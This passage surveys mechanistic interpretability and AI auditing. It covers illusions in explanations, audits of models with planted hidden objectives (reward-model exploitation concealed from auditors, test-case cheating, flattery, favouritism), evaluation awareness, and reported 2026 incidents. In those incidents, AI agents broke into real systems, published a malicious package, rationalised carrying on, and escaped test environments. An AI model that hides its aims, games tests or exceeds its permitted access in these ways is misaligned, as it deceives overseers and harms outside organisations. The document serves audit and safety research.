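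The researchers also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. The artificial features pointed in random directions, so real ones may be easier or harder to recover. Still, a bias towards common features is a problem for an auditor, because a dangerous behaviour might depend on a feature that is seldom active.

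### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Even if the network did learn the task and an explanation of how it works passes every check, a different explanation might pass them too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can single out one value for it, and Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations.

In one example, a network has two internal parts, A and B, that both copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either part is 1. Researchers who disable B find that the network still works, so they conclude that A produces the output. Other researchers disable A and conclude that B produces it. The table shows what someone who believed each explanation would expect.

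| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| If only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| If only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| If both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns can't distinguish between the explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the correct explanation and leaves a tie between the other two. Forcing each part to 1 shows which explanation is correct, but only because we already knew which parts to force.

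An earlier paper by some of the same researchers shows how severe the problem can be. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this function. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

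The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. The researchers found 85 that performed the task perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out their steps. They used a stricter check, which required that copying internal values from one run into another always changed the network's output in the way the algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even a test that intervenes on the network may not tell us which algorithm it uses.

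When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare components, but the number stopped falling at about four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

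These counts overstate the disagreement, since they treat the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation, and many circuits may differ by only a connection or two. Nobody has done an exhaustive count for a language model, which must fit a huge number of tasks into its parameters. But finding two algorithms in one network is still a problem for anyone who wants to trust the model on new inputs. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so both algorithms give the correct output for all of them. On a task with more inputs, such as the multiplication of shuffles that researchers explained in rival ways, two explanations could predict the same output for every tested input but different outputs for new ones.

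### Two older illusions

A neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the texts researchers use to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. Each neuron's sentences seemed to share a clear theme, but a different collection of text produced a different theme. The researchers attributed this partly to how BERT's internal activity arranges sentences and partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible English. They recommended using several collections.

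Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a statistical remedy for image models. They repeatedly resample the pictures and report a set of possible labels for each neuron, with a guaranteed chance that the set includes the right one. They also calculate how far a label's measured fit can be from its true fit. With 1,000 candidate labels and 10,000 pictures, their formula gives 95 per cent confidence that every label's measured accuracy is within about 2.3 percentage points of its true value. For a concept that appears in one picture in 1,000, the corresponding margin for AUC-ROC is 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too wide to be useful. The guarantees also assume that the pictures are a random sample of the ones we care about, so they don't cover the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found when they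 switched to another kind of text.

The other illusion concerns patching, in which researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another. They often copy only the part along a direction they think represents a concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that this can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose two numbers describe a network's activity. The first is 1 for texts about cats and −1 for texts about dogs, but no later part of the network uses it. The second determines the output and is always 0 on ordinary text. Researchers then patch along the diagonal between the two, replacing a dog text's component in that direction with a cat text's. This changes the dog text's activity from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the patch has set the second number to 1, but the researchers wrongly conclude that the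 network was using the diagonal to tell cats from dogs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated the method. They also argue that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model. This is a good defence of patching for people who plan to keep intervening on the model, but an auditor who wants to know what the model will do without intervention still needs to know whether the pathway is normally active.

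### Replacing one word with a synonym

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether explanations still hold when the wording of a sentence changes. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they imitate one step of a model's computation instead of reconstructing its activity. The changes, made to sentences from Wikipedia, ranged from replacing one word with a synonym to having a language model rewrite the sentence.

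They compared the 20 most active features before and after the change using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1. Two lists of 20 that share ten features contain 30 different features, so they score 10/30, or 0.33. The figures below are averages across layers for sparse autoencoders, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets.

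| Model | One synonym | Whole sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (11 of 20) | 0.13 (5 of 20) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 (18 of 20) | 0.54 (14 of 20) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 (16 of 20) | 0.44 (12 of 20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 (16 of 20) | 0.42 (12 of 20) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 (13 of 20) | 0.20 (7 of 20) |

These figures describe a worst case, not the effect of swapping a typical word. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activity for the paraphrases of each sentence and noted the lowest and highest value of each number in that activity. They then searched all combinations within those ranges for one that changed the features as much as possible, even if no real sentence would produce it.

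This also applies to the paper's most striking example, a request for instructions on how to "culture a sample". On the original sentence, four of the eight most active features had biological labels, such as mould growth and cellular processes. All four dropped out of the top eight in the altered version. The permitted rewording was as trivial as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the features disappeared at a point the search found within the range of activity, not necessarily on the reworded sentence itself. The example shows that a monitor based on these features could be vulnerable, but not that someone could fool it just by replacing words with synonyms.

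The model itself may also cause some of the change in the explanations. Its next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. If the model processes a sentence and its paraphrase differently, a faithful explanation should change as well. Stable features are not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. Ladner and Althoff point out that an autoencoder could get a perfect score of 1 by showing the same harmless features for every input.

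They therefore also calculated certified bounds. A certified bound is a guaranteed limit on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the model's real activity anywhere within the ranges, not just at individual points. They then retrained the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, penalising it for the whole range of possible errors and not just for errors on ordinary sentences. The certified bound fell by about 90 per cent and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, but the autoencoder became less accurate on the original sentences.

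The list of top features remained fragile. After retraining, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay on the list throughout the range, though the others might stay too. They think the reason is probably that GPT-2 itself is fragile. Each of their certificates also covers only one layer, and they haven't yet managed to combine the certificates into a guarantee for a whole model.

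### Matching the control to the error

Each of these controls can rule out a particular mistake, but an explanation that passes may still be wrong for another reason.

| Possible mistake | Control that can catch it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern arose by chance | Correct for the number of tests and repeat on fresh data | It may come from the inputs or the tool |
| The pattern doesn't depend on what the model learned | Run the same analysis on networks with random parameters | The model may have learned it but not use it |
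| The model doesn't use the information | Change the activity and see whether the output changes | The change may have opened a dormant pathway |
| The change opened a dormant pathway | Check that the altered activity stays within its normal range | Another explanation may fit equally well |
| Several explanations fit | Find an intervention on which they disagree | Nobody may have thought of the right one |
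| The label fits only one collection of text | Use several different collections | The label may fail on text of another kind |
| A small change of wording changes the explanation | Try paraphrases, or certify a limit on the error | The explanation may be stable but incomplete |

The inspectors of the sorting network assumed a 0.1 chance of "finding" a swapping circuit that wasn't there. They could improve this guess by running the same search on 100 networks with random parameters. If the search reported a swapping circuit in 30 of them, 0.3 would be a better figure, and the probability that the familiar mechanism governs all inputs would be 0.46 after the find, instead of 0.49. The change is small because the control only helps to rule out a misreading.

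Even 0.3 might be too low. A random network can't sort, so it may contain little that looks like sorting. The inspectors are more likely to be misled by a network that sorts perfectly in some other way, such as the small transformers that repeatedly copy out the next larger number. They should run their search on some of those transformers too, and see how often it reports swaps.

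## Audits of models with planted behaviours and of released models

Inspectors can learn how often their search misleads them by running it on networks they already understand. Auditors of language models can similarly test their methods on planted faults. One team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and another team, which isn't told the fault, tries to find it.

### A fault hidden from the auditors

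Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind. Developers often score a chatbot's answers during training with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement. The chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. The organisers invented 52 such mistakes, including high scores for any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. The finished model also exploited mistakes it had only been taught about, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The organisers also trained it never to reveal this aim.

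Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. To win, a team had to work out that the model was exploiting a reward model's mistakes and list all 52. Three teams, which could study both the model and a representative sample of its training data, succeeded. The fourth had no access to the data and failed. The data mattered because a small part of it described the mistakes, and a team that found those documents could copy the list or ask the model about it. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, because there were only four and a real fault may have no training documents that describe it.

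In the best-performing team, one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active, and found one that responded to the documents about reward models. This method found information that the model had refused to disclose, but Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentences worked equally well. The sentences and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, so the team could have connected them without looking inside the model.

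Features did better than text search when the behaviour and its cause had no subject in common. A search for texts similar to a recipe for a chocolate omelette finds only other recipes. But when the model wrote such a recipe, features about reward models' mistakes were active alongside features about cooking. Switching the features about mistakes on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This internal evidence linked the documents to a specific behaviour, which the search could not do.

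The teams also learned a lot by talking to the model, which rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When researchers had it write both sides of a conversation, the simulated user eventually asked about what the assistant was hiding. This fits the persona selection model, in which one network can play several characters.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from conversations demonstrating it. One model in each pair was then given a weaker form of training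 against confessing, and the other a stronger form. The models that had learned from documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts without such training, and about 2 per cent with the stronger form.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. All 13 sets included chat with the model, and 12 of them included one more tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

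| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many passages of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Many opening words for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

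In the three best set-ups, another AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts and the agent received all the results at once. None of these set-ups needs access to the audited model's internal activity. The figures come from the current version of the paper. When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they reported success rates of about 37 per cent with chat alone and above 50 per cent with the best prompting tools.

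Five of the tools read or changed internal activity, and these helped mainly with the easier targets. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, they changed the rate by less than a percentage point. For models with the stronger training, the agent did worse with these tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 points for one type of model and 3.8 for the other.

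One large success is not visible in those averages. Some models were sceptical about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest type of model, the March announcement says the agent never found this behaviour by chatting, while the current paper reports one success in 16 runs. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in eight. These showed features about AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. But two of the prompting tools did slightly better than the oracle, with 15 successes each.

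Another planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treat everyone else normally. None of the tools that used internals helped the agent find it. Having the model write users' messages did help, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried out different employers and noticed the favouritism. The oracle and the sparse autoencoder had read the model's activity on 50 general prompts, where its activity probably looked like any other model's.

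### Evidence the agent couldn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked what each tool revealed before any agent used it. Some tools that reliably produced good evidence still didn't help the agent reach the right conclusion.

Sometimes the agent hardly used its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did. For models that had learned from documents, the automated version of this tool reliably exposed certain behaviours, but the agent working by hand found them in only about 15 per cent of runs.

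Tools could also distract the agent, which is why a tool can be worse than none even though the agent is free to ignore it. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself. The change meant to make models more honest often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those.

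Thinking of the right explanation was often the hardest step. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Its sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked how the model handled test cases. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent attributed this to sycophancy. People have the same difficulty. Most of the data scientists looked at a false jump in income at age 38 without remarking on it.

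Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even by 2025 standards, and today's best models would probably make better use of the same evidence. The targets may also have been unusually easy. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, whereas a fault that develops in ordinary training might be spread more widely.

### What a clean audit is worth

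An auditor of a released model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects half of these behaviours and never raises a false alarm. It flags 50 models and passes the other 950. Fifty of those 950 still have a hidden behaviour, so passing the audit lowers a model's chance of having one from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

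The result depends mostly on the detection rate. The first and third rates below come from AuditBench, and the other two are for comparison.

| Share of hidden behaviours the audit finds | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% (average over all tools, hardest type of model) | 8.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 87% (best tool, easiest type of model) | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a leading company's newest model. AuditBench can show that one tool beats another on these targets, but a real model's hidden faults, if it has any, may be harder or easier to find than the planted ones.

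A single detection rate also hides large differences between behaviours. When the agent could only chat with the model, it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. If each behaviour had a 10 per cent chance of being present beforehand, an audit that found nothing would lower that chance to 0.7 per cent for the first and 7.5 per cent for the second. A report that auditors found nothing could therefore be good evidence against some faults and almost no evidence against others.

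For the same reason, repeating an audit may add little. If every audit had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding any behaviour, a second clean result would lower the chance of an undetected behaviour from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent. But if the method always finds the same half of possible behaviours and never the rest, the second audit will miss whatever the first missed, and the chance will stay at 5.3 per cent. A second audit is more useful if it uses different tools or tries different situations.

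The assumption of no false alarms is optimistic. All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent had ten guesses at each, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. If it did so for a fifth of such models, a clean audit would leave the chance of a hidden behaviour at 6.5 per cent. An alarm would raise the chance only to 22 per cent, so most alarms would be false. The auditors would need some way to confirm them, such as the switching experiment that linked the reward-model features to the chocolate.

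### What developers infer about released models

Auditors of released models have no list of planted behaviours to check their findings against. Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models, and some now include evidence from inside the model. Much of this evidence concerns whether the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

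For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic's researchers weakened patterns in the model's activity that they associated with being tested. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used this work as an example of a simple method outperforming complicated ones. The researchers could measure the effect of changing these patterns without knowing how the model recognised a test.

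This evidence makes a clean audit less reassuring. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden behaviour, and an audit would find half of such behaviours, a clean result would lower that chance to 5.3 per cent. If the model recognised the test and the audit would therefore find only a quarter of them, a clean result would lower it only to 7.7 per cent.

In 2026, Anthropic used a newer tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the tool exposed cases where the model "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. Saying that the model held a belief is a stronger claim than saying that a pattern in its activity affected its behaviour, and whether the stronger claim is justified depends heavily on how the tool generates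 its explanations.

### Putting a model's activity into words

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of numbers recording the original model's activity at one moment and writes a description in ordinary English. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. After training, auditors use only the description.

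If the description left out everything important, the second model could not reconstruct the activity. This gives the method a built-in check, but it measures how well the activity is reconstructed, not whether each sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A false sentence could survive if it helped the reconstruction or did it no harm. The descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the conversation gave clues. The researchers also used other methods to check the cases they reported.

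Agents with this tool did better than agents without it on a test that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Some succeeded without seeing the model's training data, which the losing team in the 2025 game also lacked.

It also makes things up. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of the field's recent direction, has prompted the objection that the first model can "hallucinate the cognition" auditors want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given phrase. Fluent English makes the problem worse because a paragraph about what a model is planning reads like a conclusion, whereas a list of features looks like raw data that still needs interpreting.

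### What internal evidence added after the 2026 break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public library that most Python programmers use, and 15 outside machines installed it.

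In its first report, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had often written that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that reading in September, in a longer assessment that also covered a fourth incident. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now found two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and reasoning biased towards whatever justified carrying on.

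Most of the evidence for this came from behaviour. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement about only three results, or about 1 per cent. The investigators also replayed the moment when the model committed to uploading the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model always abandoned the original route, though in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

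Investigators examined the model's internals to check whether its written statements matched its internal state. One tool measured how closely the model's activity resembled the activity that usually comes before a given word. In sentences that described the surroundings as simulated, activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" was elevated at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. The other tool, the natural language autoencoder, produced descriptions indicating that something was real for 44 (19 per cent) of the 234 actions where the model had explicitly mentioned a simulation, although the text surrounding those 44 didn't question the simulation.

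These results are consistent with unspoken doubt but don't establish it. The first difference is small, and the second has no published comparison with cases in which the model really was in a simulation and had no reason to doubt it. If the tool also wrote "real" in 19 per cent of those cases, the second result would not be evidence of doubt. Anthropic called the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and wrote that it "weakly" suggests a mismatch. It also said it trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

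The tool also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out a more innocent reading of this phrase, which is that the model was writing an argument for continuing, and the tool may have been describing that text rather than the model's motive.

The investigators did run a comparison on a second model, an internal research model. They asked it whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of these 210 answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference makes the ten more credible.

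The other 200 are harder to interpret. If most of them were rationalisations too, the tool missed about 95 per cent of the rationalisations, but if most were honest mistakes, it was correct not to flag them. Without an independent way to tell rationalisations from mistakes, investigators can't work out how often the tool misses a rationalisation, and they need that number before they can treat a clean readout as evidence in a model's favour.

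In the replays, Mythos 5 became much more likely to say that the target might be real, but it went ahead just as often. Even a perfect readout of what the model believed about its surroundings would therefore not have been enough to predict its actions. An auditor who expected such doubts to stop the model, as they would a person, would have been wrong.

### Whether earlier audits had seen it coming

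Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details through low-level access to running programs. But Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

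The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, and according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, ten independent runs under the same conditions would show such behaviour at least once about 90% of the time. An audit that never creates those conditions can miss the behaviour completely, however carefully it examines the model in others.

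Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it built a test using a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent, respectively, and only when they had correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated. It's therefore unclear how far the figures apply to real systems, as Anthropic acknowledges. The test also used an automated auditor to try to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

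In another break-in, in July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They apparently used no evidence from the models' internals. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The investigators couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. An audit of internals is possible only if someone keeps the model available or records its internal activity while it runs.

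### Two laboratories change direction

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind's team wanted problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, where its skills gave it an advantage and it could measure progress. They also thought, in words quoted by Henry, that most existing methods "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning. The best-explained circuits, such as the one for completing a sentence with the right name, involve none of these.

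Anthropic's team explained its own change a year later, on December 3, 2026. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work likely to affect safety immediately or within six to 18 months, including monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

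Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than disappointment in the methods. Developers rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out, which may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The break-ins add to the urgency. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning and actions afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although several other safeguards would have caught it. Investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what was going on inside the model when it acted, and the public now expects an explanation.

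Both changes lower the standard an explanation has to meet. A monitor for one kind of misbehaviour can be useful even if nobody understands the rest of the network, as long as its developers know its rates of misses and false alarms. But it can't replace the full explanation the teams once hoped for, which might have revealed a fault nobody had thought to monitor.

Critics of the new approach worry about this loss. One objection is that once researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that does better in that comparison will continue, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. In AuditBench, for example, the sparse autoencoder found the bias against AI regulation in half of its runs on one type of model but offered little benefit overall, so a team choosing tools by their average score couldJ drop it. A commenter on the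 post by Smith and colleagues objected more broadly that people can seldom predict what a major scientific breakthrough will be good for, citing Newton and Darwin. Anthropic's team still plans to do some basic research into how models think and how their training generalises.

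## Which claims an interpretability audit can support

Auditors who have found a mechanism can make several claims about it, and evidence that is more than enough for one may barely support another. The table lists six claims, each usually harder to support than the one above it. The ranking is a synthesis, not a published standard.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What people often offer instead | Can current methods supply the evidence? |
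|---|---|---|---|
| This part affects the output on these inputs | Disabling it does more damage than disabling random parts of the same size | A readable pattern in its activity | Yes, routinely |
| The mechanism covers a stated share of the behaviour | Its effect on each of a random sample of inputs, with an account of the rest | A high average score, or well-chosen examples | Yes, for narrow tasks |
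| It explains the behaviour better than named rivals | An experiment for which the rivals predict different results | More results that fit the favourite | Often, once someone has thought of the rival |
| It predicts behaviour on stated new inputs | Predictions that auditors wrote down first and then confirmed | Success on the tested inputs, or the method's record among people | Sometimes, for narrow tasks |
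| No other mechanism matters on those inputs | A proof that allows for the rest of the network, or a search that misses very little | A search that found nothing | Only for very small networks or narrow ranges of input |
| The model as a whole is safe | A full argument about the model, its safeguards and its setting | A clean audit, or a list of reassuring features | No |

The damage caused by disabling a part is weak evidence of what that part does, because the model may need it for almost everything. Barez and colleagues therefore also measure specificity, which is a part's effect on one behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. If disabling the swapping circuit lowers accuracy by 90 points on sorting and by 30 on picking out dates, its specificity for sorting is 90/(90 + 30), or 0.75.

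Averages can mislead in a similar way. An average score of 90 per cent could mean that the circuit accounts for nine tenths of the model's behaviour on every list, or for all of it on nine lists in ten and none of it on the tenth.

The order of the claims isn't strict, because a team can sometimes support a forecast without having found the cause. In the bracket experiment, some attention heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though disabling them did not make the network less likely to follow it.

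### Wording that outruns the evidence

Overstated claims often use too strong a verb. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from the activity in one layer, they may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, they may claim this effect for the conditions they tested. They still can't call the activity "the" refusal mechanism, or assume that the change would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

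In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence showed. Language models classified the claims, and the share ranged from 34 to 66 per cent across seven models given the same instructions. Strong wording doesn't always mean a weak result. One of the papers claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have independently replicated its findings.

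Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification." Validation shows what changed when researchers intervened. To conclude that the change singles out one mechanism, researchers must also make assumptions, such as that the intervention didn't activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu want authors to list these assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. They also found none in a separate audit of 30 papers, but the coders in that audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would seldom reveal such a section.

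*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how part of a model can pass the usual tests and still not do what its label suggests. Five attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mattered for adding and subtracting clock times. Disabling them cut the probability of the right answer to about 15 per cent of its previous value. Restoring the leading head's normal activity on the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage, and a simple classifier could usually identify the type of task from the heads' activity.

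The activity of these heads appears to carry general context from the prompt, not an instruction for which operation to perform. If it carried such an instruction, copying it from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The copy did make the addition answer about 3.4 times as likely, but a control copy between two prompts for the same operation had a slightly larger effect, about 3.8 times. Quirke ran the full test on about eight of 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer in any of them, though untested parts may still hold such an instruction.

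### Tests that break the shortcut

Biderman and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on new kinds of input where the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. For the sorting network, a short list of consecutive numbers would be a good test. Swapping neighbours sorts such a list as easily as any other, but the one-layer networks that copied out the next larger number could not sort it at all. A longer list of random numbers would be less precise, because both methods might fail on it for different reasons.

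Biderman and colleagues also want an interpretation to predict when the model will fail. This protects against a common kind of hindsight. An auditor who sees a network fail on lists of 200 items can always add afterwards that bubble sort needs enough rounds, which makes the original account seem right all along.

### Compact proofs

A proof can replace some of this testing. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The roughly 16.8 million possible lists are few enough to check them all, and the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

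The researchers then looked for a way to guarantee high accuracy with less computation. They found that the networks attend more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, and copy whatever they attend to. Using part of this structure, they proved that they only needed to check simple lists, which have at most three different numbers. If a network is right on every simple list that uses a given list's numbers and has the same largest and last number, it must also be right on the given list. Relying on more of the explanation reduced the computation further but weakened the guarantee.

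| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism: it checks every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the proof has to assume that the parts the explanation leaves out take the most harmful values they could. An ordinary ablation might instead replace those parts with their average activity. The worst-case assumption also means the guarantee holds even if the unexplained parts contain another mechanism, so it is the best available evidence that nothing else matters much on the stated inputs.

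Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe how to use such proofs to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee. An auditor who could guarantee only 70 per cent accuracy for a network that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would know that the explanation was missing something.

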